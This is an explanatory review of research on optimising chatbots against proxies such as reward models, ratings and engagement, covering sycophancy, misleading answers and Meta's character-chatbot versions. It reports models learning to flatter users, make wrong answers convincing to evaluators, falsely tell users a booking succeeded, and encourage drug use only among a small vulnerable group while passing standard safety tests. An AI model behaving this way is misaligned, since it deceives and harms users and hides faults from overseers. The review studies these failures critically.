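The experiment used one random seed and a deliberately crude reward model, which looked at surface features of the code. Better judges gave better results in other tests. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote at least 32 solutions to each problem, and AI judges picked the one they thought was best without running any of them. With two solutions to choose from, Haiku's picks earned 84% of the test score that a perfect judge's picks would have earned, and with 32 they earned 73%. For the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 86% and 82%, a drop that could be due to chance. The chosen programs did not necessarily get worse as these percentages fell, because a perfect judge also benefits from having more to choose from. In a test with an artificial programming language, the programs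 picked by a fairly accurate learned judge kept improving as the number of candidates rose to 4,096. So a flawed proxy does not always cause quality to collapse at the levels of optimization that developers use.

### Agreement in human preferences

Flattery needs different experiments, because no program can check for it. The best-known are in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, a team mainly at Anthropic that could study Claude 2's reward model. They first tested which traits human raters reward. For 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset, GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 traits, and a statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from those traits. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. However, truthfulness also made raters more likely to choose an answer, and no single trait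 changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

The team then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also preferred the explained correction overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers had no internet access, and they did not hold the false belief themselves, so a correction would not hurt their pride. The team had also made the sycophantic answers unusually persuasive by using a reward model to select each one from 4,096 drafts.

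Optimising a proxy for user satisfaction does not necessarily make a chatbot more sycophantic. When researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 ordinary drafts, the chatbot less often accepted a wrong answer that the user suggested or repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. This may be because few ordinary drafts argue for a falsehood well enough to be picked. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, repeated mistakes became more common, as did feedback biased towards what the user liked. Selecting drafts consistently produced less sycophancy when the researchers showed the reward model a version of each conversation in which the user had first asked for truthful answers.

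*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the bias in human ratings is modest and depends on how a company collects them. The researchers counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim did not deserve it. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers to their own questions, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%. In a dataset where annotators in five countries compared answers reflecting different values, the figures were nearly equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

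When users of Chatbot Arena made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. In the five-country dataset, it lost slightly more often than it won. Even rewarding agreement with valid claims can cause trouble, because a model trained on many examples may learn that agreement in general earns a reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these datasets, so their figures describe a bias in the proxy and not how that bias affects a trained model.

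The researchers trained models on a different proxy, an AI judge with written instructions. Claude Opus wrote scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. One set of rules nevertheless included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when trained with rules that favoured such values, and in 36.9% when trained with rules that favoured the opposite. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10. It appeared for all 20 values tested, but the researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. Among 20 random values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

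Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, showed that training language models to be warm can also make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A warm answer can still be honest, so in principle a developer could make a model warm without making it sycophantic. But rules or examples meant to teach warmth may also teach the model to agree with users.

### Length and formatting

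The same thing happens with features of style unrelated to the user's opinions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that, in other experiments, optimised models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. Singhal and colleagues (2023) describe a model trained against a reward model that had learned from votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The trained model's answers became longer and worse. According to Wang and colleagues, such results occur because adding length, deference or formatting is easier than improving the reasoning, so training increases these features first.

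Training against a proxy can make outputs shorter instead of longer. In the Python experiment, training against the fixed reward model made programs much shorter, because that reward model happened to overrate short fragments. Predicting which fault will appear therefore requires knowing what a company's particular reward model overrates.

### Wrong answers that look right

A proxy can also reward answers whose mistakes are hard to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people evaluate models' output from before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes and access to the text to decide which answer was correct.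 In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models in turn, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on human judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest of the available tests. The evaluators likewise wrote only a few simple tests per program. The proxy's correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

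| Task and proxy | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions does not explain the increase. Evaluators did not become careless either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after training and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

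The trained models' mistakes were harder to find. Before training, a model defending a wrong answer sometimes contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, including made-up statistics, was more convincing. The programs the trained models wrote had fewer separate functions and a more tangled structure, which made evaluators rely more on running tests. Incorrect programs often passed all the tests an evaluator wrote, though training had never used those tests.

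Whether this is proxy failure depends on the target. If the target is the share of correct answers, the training was mostly useless but did little harm. If the target is for people to believe correct answers and reject wrong ones, which is closer to what a chatbot's user needs, the training did harm. Evaluators' error rate in judging answers rose from 40.8% to 48.2% after training with the Chatbot Arena reward, and by 14 to 16 percentage points in the other two set-ups. Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often, which is good evidence that the proxy caused the problem.

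The models in this experiment are far weaker than those in products today. A current model would get many more of the questions right, leaving fewer mistakes for evaluators to miss. Its remaining mistakes would be on harder questions, where people are worse at checking, and the experiment doesn't show which effect is larger. The evaluators also worked under short time limits. Users often have more time, but many will not spend three minutes checking an answer.

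### Training on feedback from users

When feedback comes from users instead of paid raters, who see answers to other people's questions, a model can adapt its answer to the person who will rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of this on a model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round the model held conversations, received ratings and learned from the most positive and most negative ones.

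In one set of conversations, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error, and the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another set, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rated the model well if it encouraged them. The model had almost never encouraged them before training, but it did so within a few rounds. Similar harmful behaviour emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

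Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the team repeated the second experiment with a group of users in which only 2% would. The model learned to encourage those users and continued to give everyone else sensible advice. Encouraging everyone would lose the approval of 98% of users, but if the model can tell the two groups apart, it can gain the approval of the 2% without losing anyone else's. The conversations included descriptions of the users' characters, and the vulnerable users were described in ways that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held even without these hints, as long as something in the descriptions distinguished the two groups.

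This kind of fault is hard to detect. The trained models often scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared. An A/B test that looked only at averages would have the same weakness, because the new version would collect more thumbs-up clicks and nearly everyone would have received good advice.

The team's attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about success, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel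 in such weather. This would be expected if the ratings remain the proxy, because blocking one way to earn a good rating leaves the others open.

The simulated users are the weakest part of this evidence. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some users reward harmful answers, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would reward them. It also gave the model clear clues about who these users were, whereas real users may reveal less about themselves, or reveal it only over many conversations. The experiment does show that a group of users too small to affect average results can still change what a model learns.

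### Other explanations of sycophancy

Training on approval is only one possible reason a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake. Pre-training text contains many conversations in which people agree with each other, and a model that continues such text will sometimes agree too. Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was already present when Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, and concluded that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. In the experiment with written rules, inappropriate agreement remained at 36.9% even after training towards the opposite of values such as supportiveness, so most of it evidently did not depend on which rules the judge used.

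Another explanation is that the model treats what the user says as evidence. A model should change its answer when someone supplies a missing fact or a good correction, and it may do the same when a user is mistaken. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Terra and Luna, and on Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer, varying the source of the claim. The models often adopted the wrong answer when the user suggested it, so factual sycophancy persists in current models. They adopted it far more often when the claim came from an apparently reliable source, such as an expert or a lookup tool. When the user and such a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer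 sided with the source more often than with the user.

The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The models agreed with the user about as often in both cases. If they were agreeing to please the user, they should have agreed less often when the user would never see the answer.

These results count against the idea that a model works out what will please the user each time it answers. They are weaker evidence against proxy failure, because training on approval could have produced a habit of giving users' claims too much weight, and that habit would persist even with no user watching. Models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. Approval training could explain that difference, but so could the conventions of conversation in the pre-training text.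 Researchers would have to run the same test on one model before and after reward training to separate the two explanations.

Some of the experiments above rule out the evidence explanation for other faults. The prompts in the reading and programming tasks contained no opinion from the evaluator, so the models could not have been deferring to one. The false booking confirmations did not repeat anything the user had claimed. The encouragement of drug use matched what users wanted, but the model rarely gave it before training and often gave it afterwards to the users who rewarded it. In the same set of experiments, agreement with users' political views was already common before training and then increased, so training on the proxy amplified a tendency it had not created.

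Treating users' claims as evidence also seems to explain only one kind of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues took two smaller models, each with billions of weights, and set to zero 1,000 weights in each that supported factual sycophancy. The models then deferred less to users, but they also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. They found no consistent sign that the same weights caused excessive praise of a user's work or excessive support for a user's moral views. A chatbot that agrees when a user blames condensation for a damp wall may be treating the claim as stronger evidence than it is. That explanation is less convincing when the chatbot says the user's plan to paint over the damp is brilliant, and a reward for pleasing answers seems a more likely cause.

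Training models to be less sycophantic creates a new proxy problem, because models that defer less to users also tend to update less on reliable information. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, which makes Opus 5 look much better. But when the suggestion came from a reliable source, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructing models not to defer to users also made them less responsive to reliable sources. A developer who optimises only for a low sycophancy score could therefore produce a chatbot that ignores reliable sources as readily as users' guesses.

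## Experiments on whether approval tracks benefit

Most of the training experiments used stand-ins for real users, so they cannot show how often people prefer answers that serve them worse. Researchers can study this more directly by randomly assigning participants to a more or less agreeable chatbot, then comparing how they rate it with how it affects them.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots endorse what users have done or plan to do. They gave 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, three sets of messages. One set contained 3,027 requests for advice. Another contained 6,560 statements about possibly harmful acts, such as lying about when a document was sent. The third contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask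 whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The researchers chose posts where the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the author in 51% of the forum posts and endorsed 47% of the possibly harmful acts. In one example, described by the technology news site The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top commenter on Reddit said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the user's "intention to clean up after yourselves" commendable and criticised the park.

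The rates for the requests for advice and the harmful acts cover only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, and most answers did neither. For the median model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers to requests for advice counted. The results therefore do not mean that chatbots approve of half of all harmful plans.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or took the opposite view. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who received agreement, on scales that went up to 7.

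| Rating | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
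| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation, or changing one's own behaviour. Some participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. In these letters, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants rated the reply lower when told it came from an AI, but its agreement influenced them just as much.

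A company that trained on these quality ratings, or launched the version that people were more likely to use again, would end up with the agreeable chatbot. Whether this would harm users depends on whether they were in the wrong. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's readers had decided that the users were in the wrong, so by that standard the agreeable reply was bad advice. Nobody judged who was at fault in the real conflicts. The researchers had asked for ambiguous ones, so some participants were probably right, and the agreeable chatbot told them so.

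The experiments also compared two extremes. In the live conversations, one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other had to treat them as the opposite, according to instructions quoted in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The differences in the table could arise because agreement made people surer of themselves, because criticism made them less sure, or both. The experiments had no neutral chatbot to separate these effects, and the team found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

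### Ratings over several weeks

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot. They removed validating language from its answers by passing each draft through a model a second time. In the longest of their studies, they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

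Participants found the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one, felt better after using it and were more inclined to follow its advice. These differences lasted the full three weeks. The clearest sign of harm was a small difference in participants' average satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, which was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory. They found no significant difference in the time people spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them, their intellectual humility or their emotional well-being.

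The same team tested the effect of a single conversation about a conflict in a separate experiment with 1,099 people. The sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than the neutral one did. This suggests that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues measured came from the critical replies in their comparison group, although the two teams asked different questions.

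These results are better evidence that approval is a poor guide to benefit than that pursuing approval does harm. Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot higher, but on most measures it left them neither better nor worse off than the neutral one did. The only significant loss was in social satisfaction.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on whether people's ratings of a chatbot last. The researchers varied a trait related to sycophancy that they call relationship-seeking, which includes humour, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest in the user. They did this by adjusting a Llama model's internal activations, and 2,028 British adults each talked to one of the resulting versions every weekday for four weeks.

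After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than versions adjusted in the opposite direction. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout. Those who used the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended and became more interested in AI companionship, but after a month their emotional and social health was no different.

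Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those used in training, overestimate long-term approval of relationship-seeking AI. Their data support this, but participants still rated the relationship-seeking versions higher at the end, though by a smaller margin. A company that waited a month before collecting ratings would therefore have made the same choice. It would not have chosen the most extreme version, however, because participants preferred moderately relationship-seeking ones.

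Both trials tracked ratings of successive conversations. A closer test of considered satisfaction would ask people to judge the same advice twice, once when they receive it and again after acting on it. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that many people reported following an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. The study's title states that following the advice did not improve their well-being.

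Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with others. The study did not assign anyone to use the service, so something else in users' lives may have led to both heavier use and lower well-being.

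### Sycophantic advice that still helps

A sycophantic chatbot can also improve decisions, because it may give useful information along with the flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this on 30 decisions that economists and other social scientists commonly study. Some had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill, while others depended on preferences or values, such as how much money to give a stranger.

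Each of 1,510 Americans faced ten of the decisions and first indicated which way they were leaning. They then either decided on their own or talked to one of two versions of a chatbot for up to four minutes. The ordinary version imitated consumer products like ChatGPT, and the other had instructions to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Each version ran on GPT-4o in about half the conversations and on GPT-5.2 in the rest.

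To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 arguments for or against the choices, and another AI model identified which of them the chatbot raised in each conversation. On average, 62% of the arguments the ordinary version raised supported the way the participant was leaning. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given argument if the participant was leaning that way than if they were leaning the other way. For the more sycophantic version, the figures were 77% and 59 points. Both versions also scored high on measures of agreement and flattery.

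The ordinary version of the chatbot brought the decisions of people leaning in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between such people who had no chatbot. The estimated effect was a narrowing for 25 of the 30 decisions, although many of the individual effects were too small to distinguish from chance. If people had taken this one-sided advice at face value, they should have ended up further apart, as 82% of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment had predicted. With the more sycophantic version, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot, so the extra sycophancy cancelled the narrowing but did not push people to extremes.

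Participants did not prefer the extra sycophancy either. They rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and slightly less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing products may already offer about as much validation as people want. They also sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models, including several released in 2026. All raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but there was no upward trend after 2024.

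Decisions that move closer together are not necessarily better. The best evidence of benefit comes from the questions with correct answers, where the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. A decision about giving money to a stranger has no correct answer to measure errors against.

Sycophancy may have done so little damage partly because people expect flattery from chatbots and discount it. In line with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did. Participants also had little pride at stake, since they had formed their views minutes earlier about a problem the researchers had set. In the conflict experiments, by contrast, the chatbot agreed with participants about their own behaviour. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm in politics and personal conflicts.

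### Whether users simply want agreement

People may know that a chatbot is flattering them and like it anyway. If so, high ratings correctly show that the product gives them what they want. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best.

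Some users defend sycophancy. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They estimate that 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.5% negative feelings. Defenders included people coping with trauma or isolation, who valued the support. Some users protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

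This defence is weaker if users do not realise that the chatbot would have agreed with them whatever they had done. In the conflict experiments, participants described the agreeable chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, so many of them evidently mistook its agreement for an independent opinion. Someone who is told that their plan to paint over a damp wall is brilliant may be pleased because they make the same mistake, and would be less pleased to learn that the chatbot praises every plan.

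Noshin and colleagues describe other users who did notice sycophancy, and who tested ChatGPT with deliberately bad business ideas, compared its answers with those of other chatbots, or reworded a question to see whether the answer changed. About 8% of the discussion they studied concerned instructions meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. One person who had been sure that a project would succeed gave it up after learning that the praise was not a real assessment. The researchers found these discussions by searching for words related to sycophancy and estimated the percentages by counting keywords, so the figures do not measure how common such views are among users in general.

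### Using a product more and benefiting less

Even when people know what they are choosing, they may not want it on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. A host who takes this as a sign of enjoyment will refill the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away.

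Their mathematical model applies this to online platforms, and it can also describe a chatbot. It treats a user as having an impulsive side and a reflective side, and measures benefit by what the reflective side wants. Each message is worth v to the user as long as they still have a use for more. After each message, the probability that they do is q. Reading a message also costs W, the value of what they could have done instead. Finally, p is the probability that a message tempts the impulsive side into continuing automatically. If the user visits at all, the averages are

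messages per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the messages the user has a use for, and the second covers those they read afterwards only because they were tempted.

Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and nothing tempts the user to stay. An average visit then has five messages and a benefit of 5. The company could raise q by making its answers useful for longer, or raise p by ending every answer with a tempting offer to do something else.

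| Version of the chatbot | q | p | Messages per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Useful for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Tempting offers | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| More tempting offers | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

The second and third versions have the same number of messages per visit, so a company that looks only at this number cannot tell them apart, even though one nearly doubles the user's benefit and the other removes most of it. If p rises above its value in the last row, the user realises that visits do more harm than good and stops coming. Engagement would therefore grow steadily and then suddenly drop to zero.

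Temptation is not always bad in the model, because tempting content may also be more valuable. Suppose that v = 2 + 0.8p. When p rises from 0 to 0.5, the visit grows from five messages to six, and the benefit also rises from 5 to 6. At p = 0.8, the visit has nine messages, but the benefit has fallen to 4.2. With engagement as the proxy, the benefit rises and then falls, the same pattern that the reward-model experiments found.

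In the model, the company wants to benefit its users and has no interest in profit, so the harm comes entirely from treating use as a sign of benefit. The model shows only that this can happen and contains no data about chatbots. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues offers some evidence that use and benefit can diverge in practice. The researchers looked for people who liked the AI less over time but became sadder about conversations ending. The relationship-seeking versions produced about one additional case of this pattern for every 23 users.

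### Who decides what benefits a user

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's actual preferences are those of their reflective side. A user could reject this assumption. Someone who wants sympathy after a bad day may still be glad of it a month later. In that case, a chatbot that offered sympathy served the user well, even if a researcher would have preferred it to challenge them.

The experiments also depend on other people's judgements. Cheng and colleagues relied on the verdicts of Reddit readers. They recruited only Americans and acknowledge that other cultures may have different norms. Treating a greater willingness to apologise as a better outcome is a moral judgement that some participants might dispute.

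*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that requires less agreement about morals. The researchers took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit readers had sided with the person who posted, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. On average, the 11 models they tested told both people that they were not in the wrong in 48% of the conflicts. Unless neither person was at fault, at least one of them received a wrong answer under any moral standard. The researchers add that the right amount of validation depends on the situation, and leave open what an ideal chatbot would do.

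Users can also set the standard through what they ask for. A person who asks whether they owe a friend an apology usually wants to know the answer, and a chatbot that always says no fails them by their own standard. A person who asks for comfort has a different standard, and a thumbs-up doesn't record which of the two the user wanted. When people chose between three chatbot styles, those who picked the sycophantic one were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful, which suggests that many users can tell comfort from good advice when asked about both.

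Some people may still prefer agreement after learning the facts and thinking it over. Their approval matches their considered satisfaction, so the proxy has not failed for them. But their choice can hurt others, such as a friend who never gets an apology, and even a perfect measure of user satisfaction would leave out that harm.

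## Data from products in use

The experiments on people lasted minutes or weeks, and researchers chose most of the topics. Companies can observe millions of people using chatbots for their own purposes, and can run A/B tests to find out whether a new version changed what users did. Ordinary conversation logs, by contrast, show only correlations. For example, flattering answers may receive more thumbs-up clicks because people like flattery, or because the people who ask for flattery also click thumbs-up more often. A/B tests and logs usually record what users did, and seldom whether the product was good for them.

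### Fifteen versions of Meta's social chatbots

Meta has published an unusually detailed account of optimising a chatbot for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, more for entertainment and company than for information. Meta built 15 versions on top of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by April 2025.

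The team wanted to increase two kinds of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days in a test on which a user engaged with the product. Depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used the product at all. Depth can be misleading on its own because it rises when light users leave. If half the users send ten messages and half send two, the average is six. If half of the light users then leave, the average rises to 7.3, even though the total number of messages falls.

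The team could measure engagement only after people had used a version for a while, so it trained reward models as a proxy. Preference models were trained on annotators' choices of the more engaging of two replies. User-signal models were trained on data from real users to predict, for example, whether someone would click thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. The main reward in reinforcement learning came from a preference model, which predicted annotators' choices. Those choices were a proxy for engagement, which was itself a proxy for the user's benefit.

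The team tested each new version in a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. It also calculated two win rates, which measured how often a reward model preferred the new version's reply over the previous version's for the same prompt. One used conversations with real users, and the other used internal traffic from contractors, researchers and content specialists.

| Version | Win rate, internal traffic | Win rate, user traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
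|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.7% | 52.2% | −0.38% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 59.4% | 53.6% | +1.73% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.09% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.12% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.41% | +5.0% |

Most versions increased engagement, though not always because their replies were better. Version 9 could draw pictures on request, and in a separate test this feature alone raised breadth by 1.7%, as much as the whole version did.

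### What went wrong with version 12

Version 12, from November 2024, had the highest win rate of any version on user traffic, at 70.7%. On internal traffic it won only 43.7% of the time, so the reward model scored the previous version higher more often. In the A/B test, breadth stayed the same and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably, the same overoptimisation that experiments with gold reward models had produced.

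Their tests of the reward models make this plausible. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from the September batch, but on only 57.2% from the October batch. When annotators chatted with the characters live instead of reading finished conversations, agreement fell from 60.8% in September to 50.3% in October, which is about chance. After the team added the October data, agreement on that batch rose to 72.1% for finished conversations and 64.4% for live ones. A reward model can thus become nearly useless for replies from just a month later. Changes in the models probably explain only part of the drop, since users and topics may have changed too.

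Version 12 is suggestive but not conclusive evidence of proxy failure. The proxy is known, because the team trained on the reward model's score, but the harm is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the change in depth runs from −5.6% to −0.2%, and one loss of this size among the table's 16 estimates could be due to chance. Version 13 had a lower win rate on user traffic and a large gain in depth, but it was not a clean test of removing the proxy because the team had also changed its annotation guidelines and data mix. It is clearer that a very high reward score brought no gain in engagement.

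The team also criticised version 12 for using too many emojis. It describes a spike in versions 11 and 12, although its appendix shows emojis in 15.9% and 16.7% of those versions' replies, down from 20.2% in version 10. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so training could not reward emojis directly. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to copy the style of earlier messages in a conversation. The reward model may instead have given higher scores to an excited tone, which tends to come with emojis.

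After version 12, the team decided to keep win rates below 65% and ideally around 60%. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within this limit, but by their own figures version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 had also exceeded 65%, and its depth rose by 18.2%. The limit is therefore a cautious rule of thumb based on one bad result. Version 12 differs from these two more clearly in its low win rate on internal traffic.

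### Why clicks are hard to learn from

The team had considered training directly on thumbs-up clicks and on whether users continued the conversation. In a small study, both signals mostly agreed with the preference model about which versions were better, but on closer inspection the team found several biases that training could exploit.

Users often don't click the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question, but do click it for the concrete answer that follows. A model trained on these clicks undervalues questions and favours long answers. For instance, a chatbot that asked whether the gutter above a damp wall was blocked might get no credit for the question, even though it made the later advice useful.

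Users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common, so a reward model can learn to favour flattery. The ratio of positive to negative signals also varies by activity, for example between romantic role-play and image generation, so the model can predict the signal from the activity rather than from the quality of the reply. It can also credit a reply for satisfaction the user expressed earlier in the conversation.

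Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, the team used the signals only to help rank draft replies, not as rewards in reinforcement learning. The best drafts became examples for fine-tuning. This limits how far training can exploit the biases but does not remove them.

### Whether engagement tracks what users want

Even Meta's successful versions do not show that users benefited, because engagement is itself a proxy. A 19.4% rise in depth could mean that people enjoyed the conversations more or that they found it harder to stop. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, either change can produce the same number of messages. Users would probably welcome some of the other improvements Meta measured. According to an AI judge, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But the team reports no survey of whether users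 were glad of the time they spent, and a one-week test cannot reveal slower effects on their lives.

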